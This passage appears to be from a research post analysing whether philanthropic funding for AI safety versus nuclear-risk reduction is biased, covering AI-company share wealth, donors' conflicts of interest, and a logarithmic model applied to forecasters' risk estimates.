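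The small staff may explain some of the delay. Manifund found three people publicly named as working on AI resilience, and the OpenAI Foundation describes its whole team as "still small". Approvals have since sped up. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in early December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

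### Gifts of Anthropic shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its founders own about 10 per cent of the company.

Most of the shares can't become donations yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders must wait up to 365 days before selling and most other holders up to 180 days, though staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't donate most of their shares until spring 2027. This wealth can't explain the funding gap of 2025, apart from any shares that staff sold or donated privately before the listing.

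Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that already owns its shares and must use them for its charitable purpose. Anthropic's founders still own theirs, and the terms of their pledge make it voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026).

| Promise or estimate | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $167B at the end of 2025 | The charity already owns it |
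| OpenAI Foundation's grants since spring 2026 | $1B | Approved, with several hundred million paid |
| OpenAI Foundation's long-term commitment | $25B | A public promise with no deadline |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their shares, or $112B at the offering price | Voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, roughly $55B to $75B at the offering price | A company plan |
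| Anthropic staff who promised 10% of their income | At least 50 current and former staff; no published total | Personal promises with no legal force |
| New charitable money from leading US AI companies | At least $37B a year | A rough estimate in a blog post |

Anthropic also matches some staff gifts at up to three to one, so an employee who gives $1 million in shares could direct as much as $4 million to charity. Canelakes points out that the fund, the match and the founders' pledge all depend on the share price.

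Nobody has published how much of this money will go to AI safety, but a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. If the founders gave away a twentieth of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all listed funders gave in 2025. Less than 1 per cent of the founders' yearly giving at that rate would double nuclear philanthropy.

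### Whether technology donors favour AI

Technology money has also paid for nuclear work. Jeff Skoll, whose foundation helped create N Square, was eBay's first president. eBay's purchase of Skype made Tallinn rich as well, so wealth from eBay has funded both nuclear and AI grants. Hewlett, another N Square founder, got its money from the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. Facebook money paid for most of the research Founders Pledge identified on surviving a nuclear war.

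Many of the richest people in technology give little or nothing to AI safety. Bill Gates's foundation focuses on global health and poverty, and Jeff Bezos gives heavily to preschools and the environment. Elon Musk backed AI safety research in 2015, but Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of the 2025 giving from his $16 billion foundation went to another Musk nonprofit. Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency, announced $20 million a year for AI safety through his Navigation Fund, but Manifund concluded that the money had apparently never materialised.

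Knowing about AI doesn't reliably lead to funding AI safety either. Schmidt knows the industry well, but Schmidt Sciences focuses more on useful applications of AI and faster progress than on safety. The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to AI than any other large charity, yet its funding for AI resilience, at more than $130 million, is only about an eighth of its $1 billion target. It hired Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, to lead its life sciences work.

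The idea that donors prefer familiar problems fits Anthropic's founders and staff better. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that the company's early employees hoped to use their wealth to reduce existential risks from AI. But many of them cared about doing good before they were wealthy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, joined Giving What We Can as a student in 2010, when it had fewer than 50 members. While they were doctoral students, he and Jared Kaplan, who also became a co-founder, discussed which charities do the most good.

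Some of these donors were already concerned about AI, and that concern led them to work for or invest in an AI company that then made them rich. Nuclear risk has no equivalent, since someone who joins a government weapons laboratory to make the arsenal safer doesn't receive equity.

Anthropic's staff may give a larger share of their donations to AI causes because they know the field, but they also care about other causes. Takvim names animal welfare among their prominent interests, and KSL reports that global health charities are hoping for gifts from them.

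Familiarity may have a more modest influence by helping donors judge projects. A software engineer can form an opinion about whether a proposed test of an AI model will work, but would probably need advice to judge a proposal for talks between American and Chinese generals. This could raise AI's share of funding from donors who choose their own grants. It matters less for Moskovitz's money, because specialists at Coefficient choose most of the grants, and Coefficient could have hired nuclear specialists instead.

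Technology wealth therefore explains the size of the gifts better than it explains why they went to AI. Most of the money Coefficient's advisers could spend came from Facebook's success, but without them Moskovitz might have given it to something else.

### Conflicts of interest

Money from AI shares could affect which safety work gets funded. A shareholder gains if AI companies find ways to make their models safe and keep selling them. The same shareholder may lose money if governments delay new models, make companies liable for harm or stop development. Critics worry that donors with AI shares will prefer technical research that companies can use over campaigns to restrict the companies.

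Donors' ties to AI companies could influence the field even if the donors are sincere. People who joined or invested in Anthropic often believe that careful companies should build advanced AI, so they may think technical research is the best use of money. Organisations hoping for grants could also soften their criticism without any donor asking them to.

The conflict of interest is greatest when the donor can influence the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through one special share, so the people who decide how Anthropic responds to proposed laws may also decide which policy groups receive its largest charitable gifts. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, and a bad result could lower the value of its OpenAI shares. At the end of 2025, a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation nearly $1.7 billion, about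 13 times the AI resilience grants that Zaremba described. The foundation says it operates independently of the company, but it still has a financial interest in it.

Tallinn's giving is evidence against a simple link between owning shares and opposing restrictions. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet his stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. Takvim also lists Jacob Coxon among the Anthropic staff who took the 10 per cent pledge. Coxon left the company and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control.

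Nobody has compared the grants of funders with and without AI shares closely enough to measure how owning the shares affects giving. Simply counting research and advocacy grants would be misleading. American private foundations such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on funding lobbying, so they would favour research even if they owned no AI shares. Individual donors have more freedom, so Anthropic's staff could legally support campaigns that Good Ventures can't. A better test of the critics' claim would be whether the staff support restrictions on their own industry.

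Coefficient sometimes buys shares in companies working on AI safety or biosecurity instead of making a grant. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would donate all of these shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, so that its grants for AI policy would be independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares could turn out to be worth much more or less.

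The rule moves the financial interest to a charity that has no part in AI policy. But it allows exceptions, and according to Manifund it covers only investments by Coefficient and Good Ventures, so donors and staff could still own AI shares personally. The rule also can't stop a funder from hoping that a company it chose to support will succeed.

The Astralis Foundation avoids the conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. This independence is especially useful because its work includes cooperation with China and may later include oversight of AI companies. Chinese officials or regulators might distrust a group funded by American AI companies.

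The refusal cuts Astralis off from a large source of money. Its target for 2026 is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The rule apparently still allows donations from people who made money by investing in AI companies without working for them.

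## Whether the gap is a bias

The largest AI safety donors took advice from people who shared their philosophy, and some of them owned shares in AI companies. These facts alone don't show that the funding gap is a bias. A division of money is biased only if it differs from the one that a stated standard recommends, so anyone who calls the gap a bias has to say roughly what the right division would be.

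How donors came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is right. The network around GiveWell that moved Moskovitz's money to AI also moved it to malaria prevention, and mosquito nets are no less effective because that network recommended them. MacArthur may have left nuclear work because nobody inside the foundation would fight for it, but leaving could still have been a good decision. The origin of a belief matters when it makes the belief weaker evidence. If Coefficient's advisers would have put AI first whatever the facts were, other donors could learn nothing from their ranking. But Berger ranked AI third in 2014, so the advisers were not that rigid then.

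### A standard for dividing the money

Suppose donors want to reduce expected harm as much as possible and fund the best projects in each field first. In a simple model, the benefit of spending in a field is a constant, k, times the logarithm of that spending. Every doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, whether from $30 million to $60 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. Here k is the probability of the disaster times the loss it would cause times tractability, which is the percentage of the danger that 1 per cent more spending removes.

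Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that research follows this curve. He assumed that a field's problems range from easy to extremely hard, that about as many cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million, and that harder problems are no more valuable. Under these assumptions, each tenfold increase in funding solves about the same number of additional problems. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year fits this pattern, because it has stayed roughly constant while research spending has grown exponentially.

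With a fixed total to divide, donors should move money until the last dollar does equal good in both fields. The last dollar's benefit is k divided by spending, S, so the best division follows in two lines:

k(AI) ÷ S(AI) = k(nuclear) ÷ S(nuclear)

S(AI) ÷ S(nuclear) = k(AI) ÷ k(nuclear)

If AI's k is three times as large, AI should get three times as much money. Under this rule, the less important cause still gets some money, because the first dollars in a neglected field do so much good.

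### What the published estimates imply

The table applies this rule to the 2025 total of about $596 million. It assumes that the two risks are equally tractable and, within each row, that AI and nuclear war would cause equal losses. The nuclear probabilities in the forecasters' rows come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's article on its tournament (XPT). The AI probabilities come from Hadshar.

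| Estimates used | AI | Nuclear | Best ratio, AI to nuclear | Nuclear share of $596M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | 100 to 1 | $6M |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 0.074% | 14 to 1 | $41M |
| Domain experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 to 1 | $92M |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 to 1 | $97M |
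| Domain experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 to 1 | $238M |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 1 to 1.9 | $389M |
| Actual giving in 2025 | – | – | 13 to 19 to 1 | $30M–$45M |

AI risk receives about 19 times as much philanthropic funding as nuclear risk. On Ord's estimates, that ratio is too small, and donors are biased against AI. On the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, it is nearly four times too large. For a donor who cares about catastrophes of any size, the superforecasters' estimates imply that nuclear risk should get more funding than AI risk.

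Given the superforecasters' main forecasts, concern for future generations cannot by itself justify the present division of funding, however much weight a donor gives it. Even a donor who counted only extinction would favor AI over nuclear risk by just 5.1 to 1. To justify the present division, that donor would have to think AI work 2.5 to 3.7 times as tractable as nuclear work, which is not an extravagant claim. A donor who counted every catastrophe equally would have to think it 24 to 35 times as tractable.

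The second row comes closest to actual giving. After the tournament, Hadshar and the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or cause a comparably profound change. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the respondents had been less worried to begin with (their unconditional median was 0.225 per cent) and nobody asked them to reconsider nuclear war. Still, superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a donor who starts from their views but now expects such systems before 2070 can reach a funding split close to today's.

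Donors unsure which estimate to believe can also average them, weighted by confidence. A reader discussing Grilo's calculation in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* recommended this and pointed out that a small chance of a high number can dominate the average. A donor who gave Ord a 10 per cent chance of being right and the superforecasters 90 per cent would put the risk at about 1.3 per cent for AI and 0.077 per cent for nuclear war, a ratio of 17.5 to 1. This average is rough, since Ord's definition also covers disasters short of extinction, but even slight trust in his estimates is enough to justify most of the gap.

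The result also depends on the shape of the curve. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy usually treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a gentler curve, on which the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as spending grows. On that curve, the superforecasters' fivefold difference in extinction risk would justify a funding ratio of nearly 80 to 1 in favour of AI, but their catastrophe forecasts would give nuclear risk more than five times as much as AI. A threefold advantage in k would justify a ratio of 19 to 1.

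Cotton-Barratt expected his rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He cited a study in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. AI safety is a much younger field than nuclear risk, so returns on its funding may be diminishing more slowly.

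### Adding government money

The table treats private donors as the only funders, but the US government also spends about $2.3 billion a year on civilian work to reduce nuclear risk. If a government dollar reduces risk as much as a private one, nuclear risk already gets far more than its share in any row of the table. The next private dollar should then go to AI, and nuclear risk might deserve no private money at all.

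Toma rejects that conclusion because governments pursue their own security and need somebody outside to check them. A defence ministry won't pay for a campaign against its own missile programme. She also describes nuclear decisions as a government monopoly, so outsiders have influence only if they can build political pressure. From 15 years in the field, she could recall only one case of nuclear groups hiring a public relations firm for their cause, during the campaign to ratify New START. But private donors have neglected this work too, partly because lobbying and political donations bring no tax deduction. Her argument is a stronger case for funding neglected advocacy than for funding everything foundations pay for.

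Some government money has replaced private money, though not reliably. Persbo and Seyle describe how the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations left the nuclear field in the 2000s and many organisations turned to governments instead, until that money also shrank.

Probably some, but not all, of each government dollar does what a private grant would have done. If that share is s, nuclear spending in the model becomes private giving plus s times $2.3 billion. The best private amount for nuclear risk, out of the same $596 million, falls as s rises.

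| Share of government money that replaces grants | Best private nuclear giving, counting extinction | Best private nuclear giving, counting catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $97M | $389M |
| 1% | $78M | $381M |
| 3.5% | $30M | $361M |
| 5% | $1M | $349M |
| 25% | $0 | $189M |
| 50% or more | $0 | $0 |

Both columns use the superforecasters' forecasts. For a donor who counts only extinction, current nuclear giving is about right if 3.5 cents of each government dollar replace private grants, and it should fall to nothing if slightly over 5 cents do. Nobody has measured this share, s, accurately enough to tell 1 per cent from 5 per cent. A donor who counts all catastrophes needs a much less exact estimate, because nuclear risk would deserve more private money than it gets unless nearly half the government money replaced private grants.

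The superforecasters may have reasoned similarly. They put nuclear risk first in a world with no existing spending, but in the real world they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, or of 100 extra researchers' time. These answers are consistent if they thought governments had already covered much of the nuclear problem.

Grilo goes further, starting from an older 80,000 Hours estimate that spending on nuclear risk is between $1 billion and $10 billion. He treats the lower figures as more likely and gets an average of about $4 billion. Philanthropy's $47 million a year was little more than 1 per cent of that, so he doubts that MacArthur's exit made the next nuclear dollar much more valuable. He also objects to discounting government money for being badly spent, because how much good the money does is what donors are trying to find out. This is a fair objection to 80,000 Hours, which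 discounts government spending because much of it has aims other than preventing the largest wars. But it doesn't address Toma's point that governments buy something different.

A large public budget can be a reason for private donors to give, because government money can make their grants more valuable. The foundations that helped bring about the Nunn-Lugar Act spent little, and the government then paid to dismantle thousands of warheads.

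A donor who counts money from outside philanthropy for nuclear risk should also count it for AI. If every dollar of US civilian nuclear spending fully substituted for philanthropy, matching the superforecasters' ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk would take about $12 billion a year in AI safety spending from all sources. Company safety teams and government institutes add to the philanthropic total, but no reliable figure exists for how much. If they already spent that much, donors would again have reason to fund private nuclear work.

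*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* discusses a more elaborate version of the government argument. Suppose governments already spend so that the last dollar on each danger saves the same number of people now alive. A small donor who cares about the long run can then ignore those lives when comparing dangers and consider only how lasting the damage would be. Extinction is permanent, while a war that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves no lasting trace counts for almost nothing. This would strongly favour AI. But the argument assumes that governments weigh AI and nuclear risk against each other with some care, and they have had only a few years to notice the danger from AI.

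### The arguments on record

In 2024 Benjamin Todd suggested that smaller donors give Longview's nuclear programme $3 million or more a year, and his suggestion holds up well against this standard. A $3 million gift would increase nuclear philanthropy by a tenth, if the total is $30 million, but would increase the 2025 total for AI safety by only about half a per cent. On the logarithmic model, the nuclear gift does more good unless AI's k is at least 18 times as large. Todd recommended it especially to people sceptical about AI risk, who would put the ratio lower, and he thought Open Philanthropy wasn't obviously wrong to decline. Both judgements can be right, because they depend on different values of k.

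Sceptics have doubted whether nuclear grants achieve much. Around the time MacArthur decided to leave the field, SoGive, a British charity evaluator, considered funding nuclear work and spoke to several experts, some of whom worked for nuclear organisations that relied on philanthropy. The experts tended to agree that donors had a great opportunity, but a minority thought MacArthur had kept funding unsuccessful work and had left for arguably good reasons. SoGive treated this as the opinion of outsiders and didn't try to find out whether MacArthur shared it. It also reported the view that some "creative destruction" might help the field by making room for new people and ideas, even as institutions lost momentum.

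The experts who favoured more nuclear funding had a stake in it, and the sceptics gave SoGive an impression rather than an estimate. In the model, the sceptics' view means that nuclear work has low tractability. For a donor using the superforecasters' extinction numbers, the present gap would be correct if nuclear work were between a quarter and two-fifths as tractable as AI work. The ORS Impact evaluation gives some support for a number that low for treaties on nuclear material. It offers little evidence on crisis communications or limiting a war that has begun, which the sceptics' argument would also need to cover.

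Whether the gap is justified depends heavily on how donors define loss, as Grilo's estimates show. Using extinction as the measure, he calculated that AI had about 60 million times as much yearly risk per dollar spent as nuclear war. He later switched to expected deaths, which left him unsure which problem was more pressing. The switch makes sense for donors who mainly want to save lives, and it removes most of the case for the gap. Donors who give heavy weight to people not yet born have no reason to make it.

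Another participant in the discussion of Grilo's post agreed that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone, but thought that extinction odds leave out most of its long-run harm. An all-out war, he thought, could end international cooperation, release secret biological weapons, and leave a dictatorship in control of the most powerful AI. On a rough calculation from the tournament's numbers, if a nuclear catastrophe had about a 1 in 13 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects in such indirect ways, nuclear war would be as great a long-run danger as AI is on the superforecasters' extinction forecast. Grilo replied that AI's extinction odds leave out lasting harms too, and that grants aimed directly at permanent dictatorship would probably do more against it than grants aimed at nuclear war. The critic accepted that most extra money for future generations should go to AI. He had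 favoured giving nuclear work less than 1 per cent of what he would give AI, a smaller share than it gets now.

### Signs of bias

The estimates in the table disagree too much to show the size of any bias. But bias would probably also be visible in donors' behavior. Biased donors might demand more proof from nuclear projects than from AI projects, take their estimates from one circle of people, or cut nuclear giving as the danger rose.

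The evidence for uneven tests is fairly strong. When Todd made his low guess in 2022 about the value of a gift to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Why aren't EA funders funding the NTI?*, he added that he hadn't looked into specific nuclear organisations. In *Nuclear safety/security* (2023), another forum discussion, a participant corrected his account of the movement's view after a colleague of Founders Pledge's nuclear researcher objected that good nuclear projects were going without money. These remarks are informal, but they come from people whose views carried weight in the movement, and they suggest that some of the doubt about nuclear work came from people who hadn't examined it closely.

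Crowdedness is a clearer case of possible bias. Open Philanthropy's staff counted it against nuclear work in 2014, but donors have kept increasing their AI grants even after AI became the more crowded field. They may have good reasons, such as believing that the danger has grown or that government money should count toward crowdedness, but they would need to apply the same reasoning to both causes.

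Open Philanthropy also published its own standard, "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial money behind each moral outlook it finds plausible, partly to avoid the rapidly diminishing returns of backing only one. Coefficient Giving restated the principle in November 2025. The rule spreads money between broad groups of causes, such as animal welfare, global health and global catastrophic risks. Nuclear war and AI both belong to the last group, so the rule doesn't guarantee any funding for nuclear work. But returns also diminish within a group, and a funder that takes diminishing returns seriously should be uneasy about giving almost all of a group's money to one danger.

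Relying on estimates from one circle is partly a problem. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from 99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. The safety arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. In the second case, the best-informed experts would give high estimates even if the arguments were weak. The survey results fit both explanations.

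Superforecasters, who have fewer ties to the effective altruism movement, also rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk, so the ranking doesn't depend on the movement's own estimates, though the size of the gap largely does. A donor who relies only on Ord, who advised 80,000 Hours, would put the ratio at 100 to 1, while the superforecasters' estimates put it at 5 to 1.

The totals clearly show the third sign, funding that doesn't respond to rising danger. Nuclear giving fell before the invasion of Ukraine and didn't recover after it. The MacArthur Foundation made its last nuclear payments at the end of 2023, nearly two years into the war, according to its *Remaining hopeful amid global security challenges* (2024). Carnegie Corporation, however, cites the end of arms control agreements and the growing risk of proliferation in announcing new nuclear grants.

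A drop in nuclear risk funding as the danger grows doesn't prove bias. Treaty work may have become less tractable after 2022, which could justify a smaller budget for it. But that doesn't easily explain why Longview Philanthropy and its partners couldn't fund most of the promising proposals they received in 2025. Unless they misjudged most of the applications, useful nuclear work went without money.

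Concentrated funding makes any such error worse. In the discussion of *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd wrote that any single team, however good, would have some blind spots. Coefficient supplied most AI safety funding in 2025, and there is no other donor of its size to correct a mistake about nuclear risk.

### Whether both fields have too little

The ratio of AI to nuclear funding could be right even if both totals are far too low. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the US government's method of valuing safety to the tournament's forecasts. In 2021 the Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million. If a nuclear catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people, the superforecasters' 4 per cent chance of one by 2100 would mean about 17,000 expected American deaths a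 year. Preventing all of them would be worth about $200 billion a year. The same calculation for AI gives about $110 billion.

At those values, nuclear philanthropy of $45 million a year pays for itself if it removes about 0.02 per cent of the nuclear danger. AI safety's $566 million would have to remove about 0.5 per cent of the AI danger. Discounting future deaths, as US agencies do, would raise both thresholds, and AI's by more, because the superforecasters expected most of the AI danger to come later. Both thresholds are low, though nobody has shown that either field meets them. Christian Ruhl, the nuclear researcher at Founders Pledge, has estimated that doubling spending on nuclear security would save a life for about $1,550, roughly a third of the cost at GiveWell's best charities. Ruhl makes grants in the field his estimate favours, but the estimate does compare nuclear work with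 the rest of philanthropy, where most new money would have to come from.

If the gap is too wide, donors could therefore correct it without taking anything from AI. If $566 million is the right amount for AI safety, funding in proportion to the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk would give nuclear risk about $110 million, or $65 million to $80 million more than it gets. That increase is less than half of Coefficient's single grant to Resolution.

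The gap may also be too small. At current levels of nuclear giving, Ord's ratio implies that AI safety should get $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, more than the highest forecast for 2026. Someone who accepts his numbers should think that only AI is badly underfunded, and that extra nuclear grants would be a distraction.

Under donors' plans for 2026, the actual ratio of AI to nuclear funding would be between 24 and 62 to 1, depending on which plans they carry out and which nuclear total is right. A donor who trusted the superforecasters and expected human-level AI by 2070 could defend the 2025 ratio, but would need a new argument for the 2026 ratio, such as evidence that AI has become more dangerous or safety work more effective.
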